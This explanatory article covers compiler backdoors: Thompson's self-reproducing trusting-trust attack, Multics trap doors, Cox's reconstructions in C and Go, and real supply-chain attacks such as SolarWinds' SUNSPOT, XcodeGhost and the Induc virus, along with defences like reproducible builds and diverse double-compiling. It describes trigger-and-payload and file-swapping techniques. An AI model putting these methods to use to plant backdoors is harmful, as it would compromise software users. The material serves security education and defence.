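# Compiler Backdoors, the Trusting-Trust Attack and Diverse Double-Compiling

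## What is a compiler, and how is one built from its own source?

A compiler is a program that turns source code, the text programmers write, into a binary, the machine instructions a processor carries out. People who check software for security usually read the source. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this assumes the source accurately represents what the computer runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a case where the assumption fails in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A tampered compiler can put a backdoor into other programs and into every later copy of itself, even though all the source code is clean. This is the trusting-trust attack. The main check against it, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to rebuild the suspect one. A related effort aims to build whole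 operating systems from a starting program so small that a person can read every byte of it. All of this depends on how programmers build compilers.

### From source code to binary

This short program, in the language C, prints the number 4:

```
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", 2 + 2);
    return 0;
}
```

The first line brings in a description of `printf`, C's standard printing function. The third is an instruction to print the value of 2 + 2 and then a line break, written in C as the two characters `\n`. No processor can run this text directly.

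The compiler first translates it into assembly language, in which each line stands for roughly one machine instruction. On an ordinary PC, one line would be `movl $4, %esi`, which puts the number 4 into a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, where `printf` will read it. The compiler has already done the addition. A second program, the assembler, turns each line into bytes; this one becomes BE 04 00 00 00 in hexadecimal. The code of `printf` is in a library that came with the system, so a third program, the linker, joins it to the assembled code and fills in the addresses. The result is the binary, also called an executable. GCC (the GNU Compiler Collection), the usual C compiler on Linux, works this way, with a separate assembler. The compiler, assembler, linker and their helper programs together make up the toolchain.

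Working back from binary to source is much harder. With only five lines, a reader can guess where the 4 came from, but Wheeler considers it impractical to compare a whole compiler's binary with its source by hand. Most attempts to automate the comparison fail because modern compilers rearrange code to make it run faster.

Wheeler uses nearly the same program to illustrate that two working C compilers will almost certainly produce different binaries from the same source, because they choose different instructions and arrange them differently. Both binaries still print 4. A program's behaviour should depend only on its source, even though the bytes of its binary also depend on the compiler.

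### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is itself a program that must be compiled. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. For example, the Rust compiler is written in Rust, and the Go compiler is written in Go. Such a compiler is self-hosting, meaning that it can compile its own source. GCC's installation instructions recommend having the compiler rebuild itself because this tests it more completely and may make it faster.

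Self-hosting is also circular, because building the Rust compiler from its Rust source requires a program that can already compile Rust. Thompson counted this among the "chicken and egg" problems of compilers written in their own language.

Language designers break the circle by writing the first compiler in another language. The first Rust compilers were written in OCaml, an older language, and the Go team wrote its compiler in C up to version 1.4. After that, each version can build the next. Cox (2023) explains in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that Go 1.4 compiles Go 1.5, which compiles Go 1.6, and so on. Rust follows a similar rule, and Xu (2025) confirms in *Redesigning the Initial Bootstrap Sequence* that Linux distribution maintainers can still build version N + 1 with version N.

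A compiler binary's parent compiler is the compiler that produced it. That parent had its own parent, and the chain goes back, often over decades and across several kinds of machine, to a program that someone entered by hand.

Programmers call it a bootstrap when they build a toolchain in stages from a few existing binaries, and those first binaries are the seed. GCC normally goes through three stages, which GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of its manual, sets out. "Stage 0" is the customary name for whatever compiler the machine already has:

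```
stage 0 (existing compiler)  +  GCC source  -->  stage 1
stage 1                      +  GCC source  -->  stage 2
stage 2                      +  GCC source  -->  stage 3
```

Every row uses the same source with a different parent compiler. Suppose stage 0 is an old compiler that produces slow code. Stage 1 is then slow, because the old compiler generated its instructions. But stage 1 is compiled from the new source, so it behaves as new GCC should and produces good code. Stage 2 is the first binary with both the new behaviour and the new machine code.

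The third stage is built for comparison with the second. Stages 1 and 2 are different files, but they are translations of the same source, so they should give the same output from the same input. Stage 1 compiles the GCC source into stage 2, and stage 2 compiles it into stage 3. Stages 2 and 3 should therefore match byte for byte, and GCC's build system has a command to check this.

The argument is short enough to write down in Wheeler's notation, where c(s, b) is the binary that results when compiler binary b compiles source s. Let s be the new source and b₀ the existing compiler. Then

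b₁ = c(s, b₀), b₂ = c(s, b₁), b₃ = c(s, b₂),

and the test is whether b₂ = b₃. Equality follows if b₀ works correctly, if s describes a correct compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and if the hardware does its job. The reverse does not follow. Wheeler takes from the computer scientist Goerigk the point that b₂ and b₃ can match even though b₀, b₁ or s is wrong, since the test exercises only those parts of the language that the compiler's own source uses. If that source never divided one fraction by another, the files would agree even if the compiler got every such division wrong.

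Seeds vary a good deal in size. The build script for Rust downloads a recent beta version of the compiler and uses it as stage 0. The seed for a whole operating system has to contain more: a command shell, the basic file and text utilities, a C compiler, an assembler and linker, and the C library. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from the manual of the Linux distribution GNU Guix, gives their combined size as about 250 MB and describes even inspecting them as "next to impossible". (Guix has since cut its own seed, on ordinary PC processors, to a program of 357 bytes.)

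### A fact that stands only in the binary

The little program above contains `\n`, two characters that have to become a single byte, the one with the value 10. Some part of the compiler must therefore supply the number 10. Cox shows, in simplified form, what the source of a C compiler has at that place:

```
if(c == '\\') {
    c = next();
    if(c == 'n')
        c = '\n';
}
```

After a backslash, the code reads the next character, and if it is an `n`, the result is `\n`. This definition is circular, and the number 10 does not appear in it. The code still works as long as the compiler that compiles it already handles `\n`. That compiler replaces the `'\n'` in the last line with 10, so the new binary also contains a 10.

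The first time round no such compiler exists, and the code above will not compile. Cox describes the way in:

1. The programmer writes `c = 10` in place of `c = '\n'`. The old compiler can deal with a plain number, so it accepts the source, and the binary that comes out handles `\n`.
2. The programmer installs that binary as the official compiler.
3. The programmer changes the line to `c = '\n'` and compiles again. The installed compiler puts in the 10.

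The first version of the source is no longer needed after this point, because each compiler binary compiles the value 10 into the next one, even though the value no longer appears in the current source.

Thompson used a different character as his example, the vertical tab, which C programmers write as `\v`. He looked up its code in a chart, found 11, compiled the compiler once with 11 in its source, and then replaced the 11 with `\v`. He called this the closest thing to a "learning" program that he had seen, because the programmer tells the compiler once and afterwards the definition can refer to itself. If he had misread the chart and typed 12, the code for a page break, the final source would have been identical, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading it. Every later compiler in the line would still have turned `\v` into a page break.

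The Rust compiler is a real example of this. The blog post *Whence '\n'?* traces the origin of the newline byte and finds that the current Rust source defines `\n` as `'\n'`. The early Rust compiler, written in OCaml, did the same. A number appears only in the source of the OCaml compiler, as `'\010'`, which in OCaml means decimal 10. So the OCaml compiler put the byte into the first Rust binary, and Rust compilers have passed it down at least 81 times between versions 1.0 and 1.81.

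### Programs that print themselves

The escape-sequence trick carries one number from parent to child. To carry a whole piece of program in the same way takes another device, which Thompson presented first in his lecture: a program that, when someone compiles and runs it, prints an exact copy of its own source. Programmers now call this a quine. (Opening the source file and copying it out does not count.)

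The obvious attempt, a print command with the whole program in quotation marks after it, fails because the quoted text would have to include the print command and its quoted text, and so on without end. The solution is to hold the text once, as data, and to use it twice, first as a quotation and then as the code around the quotation. Cox gives an example in the language Python that fits on one line:

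```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part before the second semicolon stores text under the name `s`. The part after it prints that text, replacing the marker `%r` with a quoted copy of `s` and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output is therefore `s=`, the quoted text, and `;print(s%s)`, which together match the program character for character.

Thompson's version, in C, is longer. It stores its text as a list of more than two hundred character codes, prints the list once as numbers, and then prints it again as ordinary characters. He pointed out two properties that he needed for the rest of his argument. Another program can easily write a program of this kind, and a program of this kind can contain any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with everything else. In his example the extra material was only a comment, but it could also be working code.

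### Getting the same binary twice

Comparing GCC's last two stages is useful only if the same source, compiled in the same way, gives the same bytes. Often it does not. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* mentions the build time, the username and the build directory, any of which can end up in the binary. Other causes are the order in which the build reads its input files, the machine's language and time-zone settings, and random numbers. A compiler that divides its work among several threads may also write its results in the order the threads finish, which can vary between runs.

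Cox found that two binaries of a C compiler from the 1970s, each 12,918 bytes long, differed in six bytes. All six were part of a file name that the compiler had stored in its output. When he compiled again under the same file name, the two binaries matched.

These differences do not change what a program does, but they make it harder to tell whether two binaries are the same program. Each one needs an explanation, which can take considerable work to find. Wheeler notes that whether two different binaries behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question in every case. A computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, however, so it is better to remove the harmless differences beforehand and then require exact equality.

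For that to work, the compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same inputs. The person who repeats the build must also hold all the inputs fixed, including the source, the library versions, the compiler options, and any file name, path or date that reaches the binary. Wheeler advises repeating a compiler's original build before trying any more sophisticated check on it. He found that the repeat often failed to reproduce the original file, because many organisations do not record everything that went into it.

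A build that passes is called a reproducible build. The Reproducible Builds project, which started within the Linux distribution Debian, requires in its *Definitions* that anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The distributor specifies which files count, normally the programs and packages that users install but not the build logs. People usually compare cryptographic hashes of the files, short fingerprints that for all practical purposes differ whenever the files do, so two people can check each other's results by exchanging a line of text.

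The build environment in this definition includes the parent compiler. When two people start from the same compiler binary and their builds have matching hashes, they have good evidence that nobody swapped the finished file. But if the compiler adds something that isn't in the source, it will do so for both of them, and the hashes will still match.

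## How can a compiler carry a backdoor that its source does not show?

### A trap door in Multics

In 1974 the US Air Force published Paul Karger and Roger Schell's security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. Karger and Schell regarded Multics as the most secure system then on the market. Their evaluation contains the first published description of a compiler that puts a backdoor into its own next version. They reprinted the evaluation with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002).

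Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics considered how an intruder could keep access to a system after getting in. An intruder who relies on a bug loses access when someone fixes it, so a serious one will plant a backdoor, which they called a trap door. The best place for it is the binary, since a change there does not show up in the source. But the change disappears as soon as someone recompiles that part of the system.

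Karger and Schell put a trap door in the binary of a Multics routine at MIT, then learned that the next release would include a freshly compiled version of the routine, which would erase their change. They moved the trap door to another routine, `check$device_name`, where it compared 72 bits supplied by the calling program with a stored password. If the two matched, the caller could read or write any word in the most privileged part of the system. In the spring of 1973, Karger and Schell told Honeywell, the company that sold Multics, about the trap door, and Honeywell removed it by recompiling the routine.

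Karger and Schell described how an intruder could defeat regular recompilation, which otherwise looks like a good defence. The Pentagon's contract for Multics required Honeywell to hand over the source so that the customer could recompile the system regularly. Most of the supervisor, the privileged core of Multics, was written in PL/I. An intruder could alter the PL/I compiler to check whether it was compiling a supervisor module and, if so, add a trap door to the binary. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could add the same alteration to its own next version. The trap door would then survive "a complete recompilation of the entire system".

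They did not build the compiler trap door. They thought it would require detailed knowledge of the compiler's design and cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks in their cost table. One of those attacks, the `check$device_name` trap door, took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They added that even costs several hundred times higher would be nominal to a foreign agent.

Ken Thompson carried out the idea on Unix and described the result in a lecture in October 1983, published in August 1984. He had read about the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify, so he cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

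### The attack, step by step

Thompson's target was `login`, the Unix program that asks for a user's password. His attack has four steps.

1. The attacker adds a test to the source of the C compiler. It looks for a piece of text that occurs in the source of `login`. When the test succeeds, the compiler adds code that makes `login` accept a second password, known to the attacker, as well as the real one. The condition is the trigger and the added code is the payload.
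2. The attacker adds a second test, which looks for text that occurs in the source of the compiler itself. Its payload is the code for both tests.
3. The attacker compiles this source with the ordinary compiler and installs the resulting binary as the official one.
4. The attacker deletes both tests from the source.

With the first test alone, the attack would not last. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see it, and if the attacker deleted it, the next rebuild of the compiler would produce a clean binary. The second test puts both tests back at every rebuild. Thompson reduced the tampered compiler to a sketch of this kind, in which `compile` handles one line of source at a time:

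```
compile(line)
{
    if (match(line, "pattern 1")) { compile("bug 1"); return; }
    if (match(line, "pattern 2")) { compile("bug 2"); return; }
    ...
}
```

"Bug 2" has to contain the text of both `if` lines, including its own, so the attacker builds it like a program that prints itself. Steps 3 and 4 repeat what the programmer did with the vertical tab.

The notation used for GCC's three stages, c(s, b), makes it possible to check that the backdoor lasts. Let s be the clean source, s\* the source with the two tests added, and b the clean binary that was in use before the attack, built from s. Step 3 produces

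b\* = c(s\*, b).

The tampered binary b\* generates machine code exactly as b does, with two exceptions: it treats the source of `login` as if it had the extra password in it, and it treats s as if it were s\*. So

c(s, b\*) = c(s\*, b) = b\*.

Compiling the clean source with the tampered compiler reproduces the tampered compiler bit for bit every time. Neither a reproducible build nor GCC's comparison of its last two stages exposes the tampering. If stage 0 carries a backdoor that recognises GCC's source, stages 1, 2 and 3 carry it too, and stages 2 and 3 still match. Wheeler warns that a maliciously altered compiler can pass the stage comparison.

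He also considers other defences that seem obvious. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to help, because the tampered `login` behaves correctly for everybody who does not type the second password. A customer can insist on receiving only source code and compile it themselves, but that moves the problem to the customer's own compiler. Writing programs in an interpreted language, which another program executes without first compiling it to a binary, moves the problem to the interpreter, because somebody had to compile that.

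### Thompson's 99 lines

Thompson kept his code for decades. After a talk in March 2023, he remarked that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox asked that September and received a file called `nih.a`, for "not invented here", which contained 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The time stamps inside it are from 19 June 1975. Cox argues that the code cannot be older than June 1974, because the compiler in that month's Unix release would have processed its own source without giving the backdoor a chance to alter it.

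The backdoor sits in the preprocessor, the part of the C compiler that reads the source first and prepares it for the rest. After every line that it reads, the tampered preprocessor calls a function named `codenih`. This function compares the line with four fixed strings and, on a match, may add some C text to it. The rest of the compiler then translates the altered text as it would any other. These are the four lines, with `cc.c` being the source file that contains the preprocessor:

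| Line of source | File | What `codenih` does |
|---|---|---|
| `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` | `login.c` | adds a check for the password "codenih" |
| `av[4] = "-P";` | `cc.c` | adds nothing, but sets a flag to 1 |
| `while(getline()) {` | `cc.c` | if the flag is 1, adds a call to `codenih` and sets the flag to 2 |
| `fflush(obuf);` | `cc.c` | if the flag is 2, adds a call to a function named `repronih` and sets the flag to 3 |

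A line like `while(getline()) {` could occur in many programs, so the flag makes `codenih` change it only if the much rarer `av[4]` line appears earlier in the same file. In `login.c`, the added text compares what the user typed with "codenih" and, if they match, sets two variables so that the normal password check that follows succeeds.

`repronih` supplies the functions that these calls need. When the preprocessor reaches the end of a file and the flag is 3, `repronih` writes out the complete source of both functions, so the rest of the compiler receives them as if they were part of `cc.c`. It works from an array that holds the functions' text as a list of byte values, with a percent sign where the array's own contents belong. It prints the text up to the percent sign, then the whole list as numbers, then the remaining text. The script is needed only to fill the array the first time.

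Only one line in the code serves to hide it, by making `codenih` do nothing when someone uses the compiler's `-p` option. That option printed the preprocessor's output on the screen, where the added lines would have been visible.

Cox ran the code unchanged on an emulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix. He built a clean compiler of 10,724 bytes and a tampered one of 12,918 bytes, then used each to compile the same clean source. Each produced a binary the same size as itself. The tampered compiler's output was identical to the tampered compiler except for the stored file name, which confirmed that c(s, b\*) = b\*. Cox then installed the tampered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

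The backdoor does not appear in the source, but the tampered binary is about a fifth larger than the clean one. Anyone who knew the correct size would have had reason to be suspicious.

Karger and Schell had expected a compiler trap door to require detailed knowledge of the compiler. Thompson needed to know little more than a few lines of source text, because he altered the program before any real compiling began. Cox had also imagined a more complex backdoor, one that worked on the compiler's internal representation of a program, and was surprised by how short Thompson's code was.

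### The same attack on the Go compiler

To show that this does not depend on the simplicity of 1975 compilers, Cox wrote a version for the 2023 Go compiler, which reads its input through a function called `Parse`. He inserted a layer called `evilReader` between `Parse` and the file. It loads a whole source file and searches it for two things.

If the file is a main program containing the text "hello, world", `evilReader` changes the text to "backdoored!", a harmless stand-in for the attack on `login`. If the file is the one that defines `Parse`, `evilReader` changes the line that sets up the input so that the input again passes through `evilReader`, then appends its own source code to the end of the file, using the same self-printing technique as before. Cox had to write his own functions for searching and replacing text because the file he was altering does not use Go's standard ones, and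 the build might not have them available at that point.

He installed the altered compiler, removed his changes from the source, and confirmed with the version-control program Git that none of them remained. When he rebuilt the compiler, it still contained the backdoor.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried his compiler on colleagues, and accounts of the result differ. Wheeler states that it subverted another group at Bell Labs and that nobody there ever detected it. He adds that Thompson had also tampered with the disassembler, the program that turns a binary back into readable assembly language, to hide the added code. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, also reports that the victim noticed nothing, even after disassembling the binaries. His post summarizes an earlier paper by Wheeler, so it is probably not independent evidence.

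People who were at Bell Labs remember it differently. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, writes that someone in the group behind Programmer's Workbench (PWB), a version of Unix for software developers, noticed an experimental compiler on the research department's machine and took a copy. McIlroy, who was Thompson's department head, thought it impressive that the group found the backdoor without looking for one. In a reply the same day, under the same title, Thompson (2021) recalls that the PWB group recompiled the compiler and saw it grow by one byte, then recompiled it again and saw it grow by another. They then experimented with it until they broke the part that copied itself. The extra byte came from his own bug, and he was not sure that they ever understood what they had been looking at.

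Thompson said much the same in 2023, in remarks that Cox quotes. He had arranged for somebody to "steal" the compiler and then watched whether they would find the backdoor. They did not, but they broke it without learning what it was. The notes page *Trusting Trust* adds that PWB broke the chain by accident when it rebuilt the compiler from assembly language. Neither Thompson nor McIlroy mentions this detail.

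Cox also worked out what the bug must have been. A zero byte marks the end of the array that holds the backdoor's text. If the copying code treats that zero as part of the text and then adds a new one, the array gains a byte in each generation. The code that Thompson sent him does not have this fault, and Thompson did not keep the version that did. Cox also noticed a small error in the familiar story, an understandable one in memories from almost fifty years earlier. Unix at that time rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes at every second compilation.

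I would still take the growth and the break as established, because Thompson himself reports them and the story does him no credit. (3OHA, too, leaves them out.)

That source, 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022), names the Unix Support Group as the victim, but Thompson's message names PWB, and so does Cox after comparing many tellings. "Never detected" is right only in the sense that, as far as Thompson knows, nobody at PWB identified the backdoor at the time. The group did notice something was wrong and ended up with a clean compiler.

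The story about the disassembler is harder to settle. The surviving code alters only `login` and the compiler, and its only concealment is the exception for `-p`. Thompson did not save the version that PWB copied, so it may have contained more. But neither his messages nor Cox's account mentions a disassembler, and in another passage Wheeler says that Thompson subverted the symbolic debugger.

There is also a rumour that the backdoor escaped from Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, reports that someone used it for a late-night login at the research company BBN under the name "kt". Thompson told Cox that the backdoor could not have reached BBN. Cox adds that the code only accepts an extra password for existing accounts and does not create new ones.

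### What the backdoor needs in order to spread

PWB broke the chain by tinkering, but ordinary maintenance can break it too. The backdoor reaches the next compiler only if the tampered binary compiles it, the trigger matches the new source, and the payload works once inserted.

Small edits to the compiler's source could have broken Thompson's backdoor. If a programmer at Bell Labs had renamed `getline` in `cc.c`, the flag would have stopped at 1, `codenih` would have added nothing, and the next compiler would have been clean. If the programmer had instead rewritten the `fflush(obuf);` line, the tampered compiler would have added the call to `codenih` but not the function itself. The linker would then have stopped with an error about the undefined name `codenih`, which would have exposed the attack.

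The payload also depends on its surroundings. Thompson's uses the preprocessor's own output buffer, and Cox's had to do without Go's text functions. If someone adapts the compiler to a new kind of processor, a payload made of source text has an advantage over one made of machine code, because the new code generator compiles the added text with everything else. Wheeler counts such cross-compilation among the things the attack can survive.

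Schneier writes that the attack works as long as programmers update the compiler's source but do not completely rewrite it. Small updates usually leave the lines that the backdoor matches unchanged, and an attacker can choose lines that rarely change or supply several alternative patterns. A complete rewrite removes all of those lines. The value of the newline character, by contrast, could pass from the OCaml compiler into the first Rust compiler, although the two had no source in common, because any compiler that builds the Rust source must supply that value. A clean source does not require a backdoor, so the attacker has to predict what the next source will look like.

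In 1984 Draper proposed a defense against the attack, which Wheeler describes. The defender writes a "paraphrase" p of the compiler, a program that does the same job but is written differently, perhaps with a few dummy statements, and compiles it with the suspect binary b\*. If the trigger does not match p, the result d = c(p, b\*) is a clean compiler, and so is c(s, d), the original source s compiled with d. McDermott later suggested that a reduced compiler, or one with a lot of unrelated code in it, would also work. Wheeler objects that this only moves the weak point to whoever prepares the paraphrase, and that every user would have to repeat the procedure. His own method, diverse double-compiling, has a similar structure but uses a second compiler and compares the final binaries.

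No trigger can reliably recognise C compilers by their behaviour in every case, because of the same undecidability that prevents defenders from comparing the behaviour of arbitrary binaries. In practice, though, an attacker only needs a trigger that recognises the next few versions of one compiler.

Under the Go project's rule that each release builds the next, a tampered release could pass its backdoor to the following one as long as the matched lines in `Parse` stayed the same. Cox relies on anyone being able to start again from Go 1.4 and rebuild every later release without using the suspect binary. The C compiler that builds Go 1.4 could still carry a backdoor. That backdoor would have to recognise a Go compiler written in C and insert a payload that kept working when the next version was written in Go. This is possible in principle, but much harder than what Thompson did.

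### Is it useless to read the source?

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and that no amount of checking source code would protect anyone from using untrusted code.

Reading the source is not enough to rule out a backdoor. Someone could have read every line of `login.c` and `cc.c` on Cox's emulator, found them clean, compiled them personally and still have ended up with the backdoor. But reading still helps. Thompson remarked that even a casual look at the compiler's source would have exposed the simple version of his attack. Because people might read the source, he had to hide the backdoor in the binary, where it depended on matching the right lines and copying itself without error, and at PWB the copying failed.

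Reading the source is also much more useful when someone separately checks that the binary corresponds to it. Schneier points out that a reviewer then needs to examine only the source, which is far easier than examining the binary. Thompson did not mention such a check in 1984. His conclusion holds when reading the source is the only check, but he stated it more broadly.

Thompson's alternative, writing everything oneself, does not work as it stands. A program written from scratch still goes through somebody else's compiler, and a tampered compiler can add code to it if the trigger matches. The advice makes sense only if "everything" includes the compiler and every other program that handles the code, and Thompson noted that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could carry the same kind of bug. The US government's criteria for its highest security class were more practical.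 They required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler that they kept under strict configuration control, with a record of every change. Karger and Schell trace this requirement to their compiler trap door.

The subtitle of Thompson's printed lecture offers a different suggestion, that "perhaps" it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software. The Multics evaluation contains a case against this. Besides the trap doors already described, Karger and Schell slipped a change into the Multics development system at MIT. It was harmless, though altering a single instruction would have made it a working trap door. Honeywell shipped it to customers, including the Pentagon. About a year after the evaluation appeared, auditors at General Motors discovered the change when they noticed that a routine returned an odd error. Honeywell's programmers had not written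 the change and did not know about it, so trusting them would not have kept it out, however trustworthy they were.

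## Have compilers and build tools been tampered with in the real world?

Yes, this has happened several times. Thompson's compiler and the Multics trap doors were researchers' experiments, but attackers have since tampered with the library of a programming tool, copies of Apple's development software and a software company's build server. None of these attacks made a compiler insert a backdoor into new versions of itself, as Thompson's did.

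Rebuilding is a good way to tell these kinds of tampering apart. Suppose a developer recompiles a suspect program from clean source with the same tools. If the backdoor disappears, the tools were sound and somebody had altered the source or the finished file. If it comes back, something in the toolchain is adding it. The developer can then rebuild the altered part of the toolchain from its own clean source, again with the same compiler, but a trusting-trust attack survives that rebuild too.

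### Attacks that a clean rebuild removes

In March 2024, Andres Freund reported on a security mailing list that xz, a widely used compression program, contained a backdoor that could compromise servers running ssh, the standard program for remote login. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that the attacker hid the payload in supporting files for the build and that the release's build machinery activated it, so someone who reviewed only the program's code would have missed it.

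The compiler used to build xz worked correctly. Removing the malicious files and recompiling with the same compiler produces a clean program, while rebuilding from the original release files reproduces the backdoor. "Clean source" therefore has to cover everything that goes into a build, including scripts and test data.

The SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, added a backdoor to updates for Orion, its network monitoring product, without changing the company's stored source code. Intruders put modified test code into an Orion update in October 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By February 2020 they were adding the backdoor, Sunburst, which SolarWinds unknowingly signed and sent to customers.

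CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that investigated the break-in, describes the tool that the intruders left on a build server. It worked like this:

1. Once a second, SUNSPOT searched the running programs for `MsBuild.exe`, the Microsoft program that manages builds.
2. It read from that program's memory which project was being built, and went on only if the project was Orion.
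3. It computed a hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and compared it with a stored value. If they matched, it saved a copy of the file and put a version containing Sunburst in its place.
4. When the build ended, it restored the original file.

To avoid build errors that would have led SolarWinds' developers to investigate, the intruders used the hash check and turned off compiler warnings around the lines they had added. But the check made SUNSPOT fragile in the same way as Thompson's backdoor. Any edit to `InventoryManager.cs` would have changed its hash, and Orion builds would then have been clean until the intruders supplied a new replacement file.

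While SUNSPOT was running, every rebuild of Orion on that server reinserted the backdoor. The compiler was unaltered, so using it to compile the same source on another computer would have produced a clean program. If Orion's build had been reproducible, comparing the two programs would have exposed the attack. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later identified two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack and might have led to its discovery sooner. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers appear to have been interested in only a few hundred customers, who received further malware.

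Self-copying malware does not need a tampered tool either. In 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, by stealing maintainers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Malka and colleagues point out that the malicious code in each package was in readable source, so rebuilding from the unmodified source removes it.

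### Altered copies of Xcode

Developers use Apple's Xcode to build apps for iPhones and Macs. In 2015 the official installer was nearly 3 GB, and downloads from Apple's servers could be very slow in China, so some developers got their copies elsewhere. Someone posted links on popular Chinese developer forums to copies hosted on Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* found malware in every one of those copies from version 6.1 to 6.4.

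The attacker had added a file of compiled code named `CoreServices`, after a standard Apple component that almost every complex app uses. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* (2015) shows that the attacker had also added an option to a linker settings file, which forces the linker to include the extra file in every app. The option appeared in the build logs but not in Xcode's windows. Checking Apple's digital signature on the installer would also have revealed the extra files.

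Apps built this way sent details such as the app's name and the phone's name, language and country to the attacker's server. They could also receive commands to open web addresses. Palo Alto Networks first reported that XcodeGhost could ask users for their iCloud passwords, then corrected this. The code could show an alert with no field to type in, though changing a few lines would have added one.

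The altered copies of Xcode began circulating in March, and Chinese developers reported the malware on the social network Sina Weibo that September. By then infected apps, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, had passed Apple's review. Estimates of the number of infected apps differ widely. SecurityWeek's *Large Number of iOS Apps Infected by XcodeGhost* collects those from outside Apple. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reported Apple's own figure years later, after it appeared in emails from the company's court case against Epic Games.

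| Who counted | Infected apps |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | 39 |
| Qihoo 360 | 344 |
| Appthority | 476 |
| Apple, internally | over 2,500 |
| Pangu | 3,418 |
| FireEye | over 4,000 |

Apple's figure probably deserves the most weight because Apple ran the store and had the download records, although this does not explain why two outside teams found more. Apple also counted 128 million customers who had downloaded at least one affected app, 18 million of them in the United States. These counts measure exposure, and Apple said it had no information suggesting that anyone had used the malware to do harm.

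Recompiling an app with a copy of Xcode infected by XcodeGhost put the malicious code back in, so Apple told developers to recompile with the official version, which removed it. Palo Alto Networks calls XcodeGhost compiler malware, but the attacker added a file for the linker to pick up and had no way to get it into the next version of Xcode. Developers got the infected copies only by downloading them.

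US government researchers had considered a similar attack. In March 2015, the month the altered installers began to circulate, The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that researchers from Sandia National Laboratories had presented a modified Xcode called "Strawhorse" at a secret CIA-sponsored conference in 2012. The researchers claimed it could put a remote backdoor into Mac applications, make iPhone apps send data to a "listening post", and hide a developer's private signing key inside the developer's own apps.

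These are the researchers' claims about what they could do. The documents give no details of any actual use, and The Intercept could not establish how an agency would get developers to use the modified copy. XcodeGhost later reached developers through a fast download link. The shared month and method do not show that the two were connected.

### Induc, the closest case

Delphi is a tool for writing Windows programs in a version of the language Pascal. It comes with a library of ready-made code, both as source and in compiled form, and builds parts of this library into the programs it produces. The Induc virus altered one of the compiled library files, `SysConst.dcu`. Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, from the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes the steps:

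1. Someone runs an infected program on a computer that has Delphi 4, 5, 6 or 7.
2. The virus copies the source of the library file, `SysConst.pas`, and adds its own code to the copy.
3. It saves the existing `SysConst.dcu` as a backup, compiles the altered source into a new `SysConst.dcu`, and deletes the altered source.
4. From then on, programs that Delphi compiles on this computer contain the virus. When another Delphi developer runs one of them, the cycle starts again.

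A developer who looked at the library's source afterwards would have found only the original text. The virus had to write its own source code into the library, so each infected program contained that source, much as Thompson's compiler contained the text of its backdoor. Lipovský (2011) notes in *Win32/Induc.C* that this code was plain Delphi and easy to read once someone looked for it.

The Russian programmer Aleksandr Alekseev identified the virus on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. He dated the first infected files to January 2009, but Securelist had infected files from November or December 2008. By Securelist's dates, the virus went undetected for about nine months, although Securelist describes the period as more than a year.

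Even nine months is a long time for a virus that did little to hide to go undetected. Securelist attributes this to Induc only spreading, which gave antivirus software nothing to react to. ESET's *New Virus Win32/Induc.A Threatens Legitimate Apps* adds another reason. Many infected files were banking Trojans, whose developers had been infected themselves. Researchers had already marked these files as malicious and had little reason to look for a second piece of malware inside them.

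Once antivirus companies could recognise Induc, they found it in many places, including versions of the media player AIMP and the messaging program QIP, and CDs given away with magazines. ESET received more than 30,000 different infected files within 24 hours. Sophos had counted over 3,000, according to iTnews' *Vendors warn over Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*. These figures count distinct files the companies received and do not measure how many computers were infected. Securelist suggested there might be millions of copies, but this was a guess.

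Some developers insisted that the antivirus warnings were wrong. ESET (2009) suspected they did not realise that a program they had written and compiled themselves could be infected.

Recompiling an application with the same Delphi installation brought Induc back, but recompiling the library `SysConst.dcu` from its original source did not. ESET's instructions for developers included rebuilding the library this way with the Delphi compiler already on the machine, `DCC32.exe`. This worked because Induc had used that compiler without altering it. To survive the library's rebuild, the virus would have had to change `DCC32.exe` so that it added the malicious code whenever it compiled `SysConst.pas`, and then get into the next version of `DCC32.exe` as well.

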